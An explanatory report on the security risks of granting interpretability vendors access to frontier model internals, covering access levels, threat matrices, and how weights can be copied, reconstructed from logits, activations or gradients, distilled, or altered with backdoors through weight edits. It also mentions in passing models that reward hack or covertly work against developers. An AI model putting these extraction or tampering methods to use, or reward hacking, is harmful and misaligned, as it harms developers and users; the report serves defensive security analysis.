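# Security risks of giving outside tooling vendors access to frontier model weights

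## What outside tooling vendors do and how much of a model they need to see

Some companies that build large AI models let outside firms, called tooling vendors, inspect, debug or modify those models with the vendors' own software or staff. The most capable models are mostly closed, meaning that the developer sells use of the model but keeps its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, secret. A vendor therefore needs access that ordinary customers do not have, and thieves, saboteurs and dishonest employees can then try to reach the model through the vendor instead of through the laboratory. The risk to the laboratory depends largely on the vendor's methods, since some need only the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs, while others need permission to change the model itself.

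### Weights, activations and gradients

A language model is a long series of calculations. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In simplified form, a layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the input list, W is a large table of numbers, b is a shorter list, and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The numbers in W and b are the model's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every user and question. The result h is a list of activations, intermediate numbers that exist only while the model processes a particular input. In current language models, each layer adds its result to a running list called the residual stream. Much of the research in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it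 produces an output, examines the residual stream.

A gradient measures how much some quantity would change if one weight or activation changed slightly. To train a model, the developer runs an example through it, measures the error, computes the gradient of the error for every weight, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Computing gradients on a trained model shows which weights and activations a given answer depended on.

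The weights are the most valuable of these numbers to a thief. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, explained why in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost, on RAND's estimate, less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Both figures are now old, but they show how much a thief saves by skipping the data collection, research and training run. The thief needs only hardware and the model's architecture, the plan of its layers, which a capable attacker may be able to infer from the weights. Nobody monitors the stolen copy or enforces usage rules on it, and the developer cannot recall it.

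RAND also thought weights were easier to defend than most secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so an attempt to copy them out is conspicuous. Most people who work with the weights also never need to read them freely, so a developer can keep them behind interfaces that resist copying. Interpretability is an awkward exception because the work consists of examining the model's internals.

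### Goodfire, and how a vendor differs from an assessor

One such vendor, the American start-up Goodfire, released Ember in December 2024. Ember was a hosted service that let customers read and adjust the internals of two of Meta's Llama models. It worked with features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to something a person can name, such as conciseness or technical explanation. In one demonstration, Goodfire's engineers detected the pattern that accompanies a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) and responded by turning up the model's refusal feature. The same control can also turn refusal down. Goodfire withdrew Ember's demonstration and programming interfaces in February 2026, according to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers.

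Goodfire's later product, Silico, dates from April 2026. Goodfire presents it as a workspace for training and debugging models, in which an AI agent plans and runs the experiments. Customers can run a "health check" for faults such as undertraining, trace a failure to its internal cause, and then change the model's behaviour or its training. Enterprise customers pay $1,000 per seat per month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam; a research engagement staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can cost seven figures. A laboratory using the platform has to trust the software and the agent acting through it, whereas in a staffed engagement it has to trust a few engineers whom it can name.

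Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026, illustrates the scale of the work using Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang, an open-source inference server (the program that runs a model efficiently across many processors), to copy out activations as the model processed text. Capturing one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia, produced roughly 33 terabytes of compressed data. A machine with eight processors handled 14,000 tokens a second, so ten such machines could finish the job in six hours.

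At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes. Goodfire's legitimate harvest was about sixteen times that size. If a vendor routinely moves that much data over a network, RAND's hope that a stolen copy of a closed model would stand out by its size seems less realistic.

Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, the Llama models and DeepSeek's R1, the 671-billion-weight model studied in Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, so there were no secret weights to steal. That is no longer true of all Goodfire's work, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Goodfire among four organisations that will examine OpenAI's models from the inside.

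The same announcement names METR and Apollo Research, which are assessors. They test what a developer claims about a model and report at least partly to people outside the company. METR measures, among other things, how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve the models, according to OpenAI, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

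Vendors and assessors tend to need different access, though the boundary between them is blurred. Goodfire also intends to publish some of what it learns, and Apollo was an early user of Ember. An assessor can learn a lot by prompting the model and reading its answers, and the job ends with a report. A debugging tool has to reach the model's internals and stays useful throughout training, so a vendor's access will tend to be deeper and last longer. Vendors also have commercial ties that an assessor would try to avoid. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's backers, and its rival OpenAI looked into buying the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

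### The techniques and the access each one needs

The least demanding of the common techniques is the probe, a small classifier that takes the activations h at some layer and returns a probability. The usual form is σ(w·h + b), where w and b are a few thousand numbers that researchers fit on labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating instead of doing the task. It reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating, which the probes detected in real time. Somebody has to see activations to fit a probe, but the laboratory can then run it on its own servers and share only the score.

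Researchers using a probe must know beforehand what to look for. Sparse autoencoders remove that requirement but need more data. An autoencoder has an encoder that turns h into a much longer list z, nearly all of whose entries are zero, and a decoder that rebuilds h from z. Researchers train the pair to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣ|z|, where ĥ is the rebuilt list and λ sets the penalty on non-zero entries. Because so few entries may be active at once, each tends to correspond to one recognisable concept, and these are the features that Ember offered. Tens of millions of tokens are enough for a small model, but Goodfire needed billions for one the size of Kimi K2 Thinking.

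Gradient attribution is used more narrowly, to estimate which features mattered for a particular output. Let m be the model's score for that output and a the strength of one feature. Then a × ∂m/∂a estimates how far the score would fall without the feature. For example, if a is 3 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated fall is 1.5. The estimate is inexact because the network is not linear, so careful researchers check it by removing the feature and running the model again. Computing the gradients means working backwards through the layers, so the machine that does it must hold the weights, but an analyst can read the results without having access to them.

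Unlike these methods, activation steering changes how the model behaves. The operator picks a direction v in the activations, such as one found by an autoencoder, and replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector. Goodfire steered Kimi K2 Thinking this way in the middle of its written reasoning, which ordinary prompting seldom achieves. It built the steering on the server it had already modified for reading activations, and reported that its earlier engineering choices made steering easier to add. In practice, reading activations and changing them are therefore often separated by a permission setting rather than a technical barrier.

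Weight editing changes the model's stored numbers, replacing a layer's weight matrix W with W + ΔW. A narrow edit can take the form ΔW = uvᵀ, which adds u(v·x) to what the layer computes for an input x. When x has no component along v, the added term is zero and the layer behaves as before. Such an edit can therefore repair a fault precisely, but an unauthorised one is hard to notice for the same reason. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes the weights more broadly.

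A vendor can also inspect the training itself. For this it works with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, along with the training examples and the gradients they produce. Ai2, a Seattle institute that releases its models with the data and code behind them, described in September 2026 how Goodfire used those releases to predict changes in a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, and test targeted fixes. This work lets a developer deal with a problem before it reaches the finished model. But it also shows the vendor how the model was trained, which a closed laboratory keeps secret along with the weights.

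| Technique | Read access needed | Write access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations at one or a few layers | None |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations in bulk, for millions or billions of tokens | None |
| Gradient attribution | Activations and gradients | None |
| Activation steering | Activations, to find the direction | Activations, while the model runs |
| Weight editing | Weights, usually with activations and gradients | Weights, lastingly |
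| Inspection during training | Checkpoints, training data, activations, gradients | None to observe; training data, training objective or weights to apply a fix |

Vendors can use probes, autoencoders, attribution and steering without holding the weights, as long as someone runs the model for them. Even a weight edit does not strictly require the vendor to have write access, since the laboratory's engineers could review and apply a proposed change. This is slower, and an agent that runs many experiments in a row would lose much of its advantage.

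### Where the vendor's work takes place

The simplest arrangement is for the laboratory to send the weights to the vendor. The vendor can then try any technique at its own pace, but there is now a copy of the weights on machines that the laboratory does not control. Meta did something similar in February 2023, when it distributed LLaMA to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta had no way to undo this. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classes the episode as accidental exposure.

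Alternatively, the laboratory can install the vendor's software inside its own network, perhaps with some of the vendor's staff on site, so that the weight files stay where they are. The risk then comes from the code. Goodfire's modified inference server is a reasonable example of such code. It runs inside the program that has the weights in memory, and it normally copies large amounts of data to disk, so a compromised version could copy the weights instead. The laboratory can reduce this risk by reviewing the code and disconnecting the machine from the internet, though it must repeat the review with every update.

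A vendor may instead work through an interface, sending requests to a model that the laboratory runs and receiving only what the laboratory chooses to return. Goodfire's Ember was a similar interface, except that the vendor ran the model and its customers sent the requests. The laboratory decides which layers a vendor may read, how much it may read, and whether it may steer the model. This gives the vendor less flexibility, because a new technique may need an operation that nobody has built into the interface yet. Some risk also remains, because an attacker could piece together information about the model from a very large number of permitted answers.

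Contracts can mix these arrangements. Goodfire's work at OpenAI combines embedded researchers with Goodfire's own platform, so it is closest to bringing the code to the weights.

### Whom the protection has to stop

RAND sorts attacks on model weights into five categories by the resources and skill behind them: amateur attempts; opportunistic efforts by professionals; attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders; standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which are mostly arms of states; and top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these categories. A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, one at SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 can probably stop a state's routine operations. RAND words SL5 more cautiously, requiring only a plausible claim that the developer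 can stop most top-priority state operations.

These thresholds lie on a continuum and come from expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government security specialists. Its estimates of which attackers could carry out which attacks are rough averages of the experts' opinions, which RAND acknowledged sometimes differed sharply.

An engineer at the vendor who sells access or is blackmailed is an insider, so a laboratory that has given a vendor broad access needs at least SL3 protection against that person. A security level describes the protection around a particular copy of the weights, so if a laboratory at SL4 sends the weights to a vendor at SL2, the model is protected only to SL2.

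It is hard to place a real vendor on this scale from the outside. Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports that independent auditors found no exceptions. SOC 2 Type II is a common commercial audit of whether a company's security controls worked as described over a period of time. A vendor without it would be a poor choice, but the auditors do not test the company against a class of attacker, so a pass can't be converted to an SL number.

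RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and deliberately left out the model's integrity. Its five security levels were therefore not meant to grade the danger from a vendor with permission to change the model.

### RUSI's access levels and risk matrix

The paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert does discuss tampering. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published it in May 2026. Google, one of the developers that must decide how much outsiders may see, supported the project, and the paper carries the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. It draws on three workshops in late 2025 and on consultations, with 39 experts in all, some of them from frontier laboratories.

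Hurel and colleagues use three access levels. At AL1, or black-box access, the outsider can query the model, see its outputs and read basic documentation. AL2, or grey-box access, adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each output token or a selection of activations, and may include fine-tuning on the outsider's own data. AL3, or white-box access, covers everything, including the weights, architecture, activations, gradients, training data and the developer's internal documents. A probe on one layer could fit within AL2, but most of a tooling vendor's other work falls under AL3 because it needs gradients or unrestricted activations. The scale is limited for assessing vendor access because AL3 groups gradients with the weight files, and a vendor may need gradients every day without ever needing the files.

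The risks fall into seven categories. Model theft means getting a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation (training an imitation on the model's outputs). Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one. Model manipulation means changing the model itself, while a jailbreak gets round its safety controls. The other three are accidental exposure, credential compromise (someone steals the outsider's passwords or keys) and access persistence (access continues after the period the developer granted). The matrix has an eighth column for weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, which is classed as an outcome of the other seven.

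A high rating means that the type of access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that an attack would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means that the access meaningfully helps, and a low rating means that its contribution is indirect or limited. These are the ratings for the five types of access that matter most to a tooling vendor. A dash marks combinations that Hurel and colleagues considered not applicable.

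| Risk | Queries | Reading internals | Writing internals | Training data | Computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| Jailbreak | High | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
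| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | – | High |

Write access to the internals has four high ratings in the full matrix, and no other type of access has more than two. Hurel and colleagues rank it as the riskiest because it lets an attacker tamper with the model's behaviour directly. A successful jailbreak affects only one session, whereas a change to the model affects everyone who uses it afterwards. The attacker might strip out the safety training or insert a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. If nobody revokes the write access, the attacker could keep making changes. Read access to the internals is more dangerous for theft, because anyone who can read the weights can copy them.

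The paper calls the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and expects others to reclassify them according to context. The ratings draw on academic research, public incident reports and the workshops. The paper also says that some of the threats are hypothetical and that little information about real incidents is public. The matrix therefore records informed judgments of likelihood and severity, not measured frequencies. It covers outside evaluators and independent researchers, so applying it to commercial debugging firms goes slightly beyond its stated scope, although the types of access are the same.

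Some rows are too broad for a decision about a particular vendor. The row for reading internals covers both a few activations from one layer and the complete weight files, and its high rating for theft is mainly due to the weight files. Another row combines steering during an experiment, which leaves no lasting change in the model, with permanent edits to the weights. The medium rating for theft under write access is also misleading on its own, because a vendor that can edit weights freely can in most set-ups read them too. For such a vendor, a laboratory should use the higher of the read and write ratings for each risk, which makes six of the eight risks high.

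## How a model's weights can be copied or reconstructed

Most thefts of a model would involve copying its weight files. But someone who sees enough of the values a model computes internally can also calculate its weights, so withholding the files from a vendor may not prevent the vendor from obtaining the model.

### Copying the files

Copying N weights of b bytes each over a link that carries r bits a second takes 8Nb/r seconds. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, a speed many households can buy, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

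| Storage per weight | Size of a trillion-weight model | At 1 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2 TB | 185 days | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 byte | 1 TB | 93 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| Half a byte | 0.5 TB | 46 days | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |

A thief can shorten the transfer by first quantising the model, which means rounding each weight so that it takes up fewer bits. Going from two bytes per weight to half a byte cuts the transfer time to a quarter, with some loss of quality.

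A cap on outgoing data, known as an egress limit, can stretch a theft over the network from hours to months, which leaves time to notice it, though it doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. But legitimate interpretability work may need a fast link. Goodfire collected 33 terabytes of activations in six hours, or about 12 gigabits a second, and a link of that speed could transfer a 1-terabyte model in eleven minutes. At 1 megabit a second, transferring the same activations would take more than eight years. A vendor can therefore work under a strict cap if it analyses activations inside the laboratory, but not if it takes them away in bulk.

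### Two models that leaked through approved recipients

In 2023, Meta gave the LLaMA weights only to researchers it approved case by case, CyberScoop reported. A spokesperson said the aim was to share models with researchers to help evaluate them, which is also the usual reason for giving an assessor access. The month after the release, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Copies spread quickly, and one user filed a request on Meta's code-sharing page asking the company to add the link there.

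A customer's employee leaked a model belonging to Mistral, a French AI company. According to VentureBeat, an account called "Miqu Dev" uploaded files named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, on about 28 January 2024, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users suspected the model was Mistral's because it used Mistral's prompt format. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 so that a few selected customers could start work quickly.

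The leaked copy was quantised, but The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most of the first community tests. Another user soon circulated a version converted back to higher precision. The conversion could not restore the digits that quantisation had removed, but people expected further-trained versions soon.

Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, a mark that lets an owner recognise its model. If a developer marks each recipient's copy differently, it can also use the mark to tell whose copy leaked. Mensch knew within days that the source was a customer's employee, but he did not say that he learned this from the watermark, or that Mistral had marked the copies individually. The watermark did not prevent the upload or recover the files. Mensch left a comment on the upload suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution",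 and seems not to have demanded the files' removal.

A watermark is thus mainly a deterrent, and it works best on those who expect consequences if they are identified, such as a vendor with a contract and a reputation to protect. A foreign intelligence service that has broken into the vendor's network has much less reason to fear being identified, and the watermark would identify the vendor instead.

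### What the outputs reveal

A person with no access to the files can still learn something about the weights from the model's outputs. To choose the next token, a language model multiplies its last list of activations, the hidden state g, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, z = Wg, is a list of scores called logits, which the software converts to probabilities. The hidden state is much shorter than the list of logits. In the largest LLaMA model, the hidden state has 8,192 entries and the list of logits has 32,000.

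*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) exploits the fact that a model's hidden state is shorter than the list of logits computed from it. If the hidden state has h entries, every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same h columns of the output weight matrix. An attacker can send more than h random prompts and collect the resulting lists. Once h of them are independent, every further list is a combination of earlier ones, so counting the independent lists gives h, the model's width. In a check on the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, its true width.

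A standard procedure called singular value decomposition then splits the table into factors, one of which equals WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. Logits alone are not enough to determine G, because a model with WG in place of W and G⁻¹g in place of g would produce identical outputs: (WG)(G⁻¹g) = Wg. An attacker who can also read the hidden states can solve for W itself.

Commercial services did not return logits for every token. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a bias to their logits. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. They compared each token's log-probability with the reference token's and subtracted the known bias, which gave the token's original logit relative to the reference. They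 repeated this until they had covered the vocabulary.

The researchers tested the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. Finding the width cost $1 for ada and $2 for babbage, and recovering the whole matrix (up to G) cost $4 and $12. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, finding the width cost $200. They estimated that recovering its matrix would cost about $2,000 but did not do it, to keep those weights secure. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right.

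OpenAI and Google both responded by changing their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The defences Carlini and colleagues suggested include removing the bias option, adding noise to the logits, and refusing any request that combines a bias with log-probabilities, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the log-probabilities does not fully stop the attack, because an attacker who can still set a bias can raise and lower it until the model outputs a different token. One version of this method recovered logits accurately with fewer than four queries per logit.

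The attack obtained a small part of the model. In the largest LLaMA model, the final matrix would hold about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond this layer, because nonlinear functions separate it from earlier layers. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies theoretically how to recover deeper weights from outputs alone, though in a simplified setting without immediate practical implications.

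### Solving for the weights from activations

Nonlinear functions protect a model's inner layers only from someone limited to the model's inputs and outputs. A vendor that records a layer's inputs, and its outputs before the nonlinear function is applied, has a set of linear equations in which the layer's weights are the unknowns.

Suppose that a layer takes in two numbers and returns two, and that its unknown weight matrix has the top row (a, b) and the bottom row (c, d). The vendor records two tokens:

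- The first goes in as (1, 1) and comes out as (3, 2).
- The second goes in as (1, 2) and comes out as (4, 5).

The top row must satisfy a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 4, so b = 1 and a = 2. The bottom row must satisfy c + d = 2 and c + 2d = 5, so d = 3 and c = −1. The vendor now has the whole layer without having opened a weight file. This works only if the two tokens are linearly independent. A second input of (2, 2) would have produced (6, 4), which is double the first output and adds no information.

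The same method works at any size. If W is a layer's weight matrix, and the columns of X and Y are its recorded inputs and outputs, then Y = WX and W = YX⁻¹. A layer with n inputs needs n independent tokens, or n + 1 if it also adds constants to its outputs. Each token passed through the model supplies an equation for every layer, so the number of tokens needed depends on the widest layer, not on the total number of weights. A model 8,192 wide, with inner layers four times as wide, would need about 33,000 tokens, or about 25,000 words of text. Goodfire's autoencoder work used 3 billion tokens. A token limit generous enough for legitimate interpretability research will not stop a reconstruction.

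Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, stole weights from GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, both tiny by current standards. They studied a kind of encrypted computing in which the server hides its weights but lets the client calculate the nonlinear steps, so the client sees activations. As a defence, the server shuffles each list of activations before sending it. Li and colleagues sent the same prompt repeatedly. Small random rounding errors in the encryption scheme changed the activations only slightly between runs, so they could match the numbers in one shuffled list to their nearest neighbours in another, put all the lists in the same order, and solve the equations for the weights. The stolen layers had their rows and columns in a different order from the originals but computed the same function.

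The attack needed 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and roughly 49,000 for GPT-2, at an estimated cost of less than a dollar. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The copy of GPT-2 initially had a perplexity of 47.9, compared with 21.1 for the original, but a few minutes of further training lowered it to 21.2. The copy of Pythia-70m improved from 44.5 to 32.4 with further training, compared with 31.8 for the original. A thief with some computing power can therefore start from a fairly rough reconstruction.

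A vendor with permission to read activations would not have to undo any shuffling and could choose varied prompts, but it would still face considerable practical limits on a frontier model, including limited numerical precision. Suppose the second token in the example had been (1, 1.01), almost the same as the first. Its true output would be (3.01, 2.03). If the recording software rounded this to one decimal place, the equations for the top row would become a + b = 3 and a + 1.01b = 3.0, and solving them would give (3, 0) instead of (2, 1). Li and colleagues had this problem because their inputs were nearly identical, and they collected sixteen times the minimum number of queries to compensate. More varied text would help a vendor, but production models often calculate with only 8 or 16 bits per number, and Li and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as models grow.

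Incomplete coverage is probably the greater obstacle. Interpretability researchers often record the residual stream at only one or a few layers. Several weight matrices and nonlinear steps lie between two such readings, so the attacker cannot simply solve for the weights and would have to train a substitute that reproduces the readings. Many large models also send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, so the attacker needs data from enough tokens through every expert. Activations may also barely vary in some directions. The weights that act on those directions would stay unknown, though a stolen copy would seldom need them. GPT-2 Small's hidden state has 768 numbers, but Carlini and colleagues found that it effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

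In the example, the vendor recorded four output numbers to find four weights. In general, running n tokens through a layer with n inputs and m outputs produces nm output numbers, one for each weight. Without compression, the recordings for a trillion-weight model therefore contain at least a trillion numbers, so an egress limit slows this kind of theft at least as much as it slows plain copying.

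The risk of sharing activations thus varies widely. A laboratory that gives a vendor the full-precision inputs and outputs of every linear layer should guard those recordings as carefully as the weight files. Activations from a single point in the residual stream are far less sensitive, and many probes need only those.

### Gradients give the weights away faster

With gradients, any single token is enough to recover the 2 × 2 layer's weights. The layer's first output is 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. The gradient of that output with respect to the inputs is (2, 1), which is the top row of the weight matrix. The gradient of the second output is the bottom row.

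*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) addresses a problem for companies that wanted to explain their models' decisions to customers, often by showing which parts of an input had mattered, while keeping the models secret. Many such explanations are gradients or closely related to them, and Milli and colleagues pointed out that for a linear model, a single gradient is the complete list of weights.

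They then worked out a method for networks with one hidden layer, whose units output zero whenever their input is negative. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and the gradient is constant within each region. Crossing from one region to the next switches a single unit on or off, and the gradient jumps by that unit's weights. The algorithm draws a random line through the space, finds each jump by binary search, and recovers the unit's weights except for their overall sign, which it determines by solving a further set of equations. For h hidden units it needs on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of inputs. Without gradients, the number of queries needed is multiplied by roughly the number of inputs.

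Milli and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers to match the targets' gradients as well as their outputs. Copying a small network that recognises handwritten digits to 95 per cent accuracy took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging each gradient over slightly altered inputs, which some explanation tools do to make their pictures cleaner, did almost nothing to prevent copying.

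According to Carlini and colleagues, the exact methods that followed from this work do not scale to production language models, which are vastly larger, take in discrete tokens, and contain attention and other components that the methods cannot handle. But some of those difficulties arise because the attacker has no access to the model's internals. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, describes gradient access as a high-bandwidth way to learn a model even when its parameters stay secret. A vendor allowed to request the gradient of any activation with respect to any earlier one can recover a linear layer's weights row by row, as in the 2 × 2 case. Attribution rarely requires this much access, since the laboratory can calculate each feature's contribution itself and return only that.

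### Imitating the model instead

An attacker who mainly wants the model's abilities may instead use distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers without copying its weights. The imitation has different weights and often a different architecture, and it reproduces the original's behaviour only approximately. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but competitors can also do it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

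Later figures are much larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency issued an advisory on distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that none of these disclosures measures how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much ability the imitators gained, and the attributions come from a company that competes with the firms it accuses.

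All these campaigns used the kinds of accounts open to customers, so keeping vendors out would not have prevented them. A vendor's account could still be more useful for copying a model than a customer's. It may give access to unreleased models, with higher usage limits and weaker safeguards, and it may return probabilities or activations, which contain more information per query than text does. Carlini and colleagues left open whether extracting weights through an interface is more dangerous than distillation through the same interface. A vendor with deep access can combine extraction and distillation, since a partial reconstruction is a good starting point for training an imitation.

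### Know-how that leaves in people's heads

A vendor's engineers also learn how a laboratory builds its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to this knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better architecture, a way of cleaning training data or a method of training a model further after the basic version exists. Such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

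A thief who steals a weight file gets a working model immediately, but only that model. An insight into how to build models can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. An insight may also be so small that an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the network, would not stop it from leaking. Participants in RAND's workshop remarked that the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

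Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in nine categories, drawing on the literature and on 20 experts. They carried 38 of them over from RAND's earlier study of weights, including model extraction through queries, on whose plausibility experts had differed widely. The six new ones are mostly low-tech:

- former employees, who may not realise that what they remember is secret
- elicitation, in which someone draws information out of a researcher through apparently innocent conversation
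- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting recording devices inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets when it meets a trigger

The experts thought even amateurs could feasibly gain access through former employees. Looking over people's shoulders can also be easy. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, hired testers obtained sensitive information this way in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half the attempts took under 15 minutes.

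The catalogue collects expert judgements and is, by its own account, not exhaustive, but much of it applies closely to tooling vendors. An engineer who has spent months tracing faults in one laboratory's training data will know which methods failed there. Even an honest engineer can hardly forget this when advising a competitor, and a confidentiality agreement is hard to enforce against a hunch about what to try next.

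RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing sensitive knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the second of its five levels for protecting insights, teams share research only with those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with their own confidentiality agreements, and the fifth bars anyone from working across the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that compartmentalisation is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine findings from several areas. It would be harder still for a debugging vendor, which may need to connect a model's behaviour with its activations, its checkpoints and its training data. A laboratory can give each engineer only part of the problem, but the engineers will then find fewer faults.

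## How a model can be altered through write access

A vendor that can edit weights, fine-tune, steer or adjust training can change the model that the laboratory goes on to use and sell, whereas a thief who copies a model leaves the laboratory's own copy intact. The altered model might refuse fewer dangerous requests, contain a backdoor, repeat a false claim, or work less well. The cause could be a dishonest engineer, an intruder using an engineer's account, or a mistake.

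According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accuses an intern of sabotaging an internal training project by tampering with its code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. The company dismissed him in August and is seeking 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages. These are one side's allegations, and ByteDance says that the interference affected only one research project. But a vendor's engineer who adjusts training would have much the same opportunity.

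Honest mistakes can cause similar damage. The narrow weight edit described earlier adds u(v·x) to a layer's output. Suppose engineers choose v = (1, 0) to repair a fault. The edit doesn't change the output for an input of (0, 2), but it adds 0.4u to the output for an unrelated input of (0.4, 2). Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and few inputs are exactly perpendicular to v, so a repair usually has small effects elsewhere that engineers must test for.

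Strange behaviour is weak evidence of sabotage. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), benign failures can resemble a backdoor. Models also develop backdoor-like weaknesses during ordinary training, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The report concludes a backdoor research programme that IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, announced in 2019.

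### Editing the weights directly

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin changed a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights. They used Rank-One Model Editing, a published method for correcting facts that adds a matrix of the form uvᵀ to one of the model's weight matrices. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but answered other questions normally. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, differed from the original's by 0.1 per cent.

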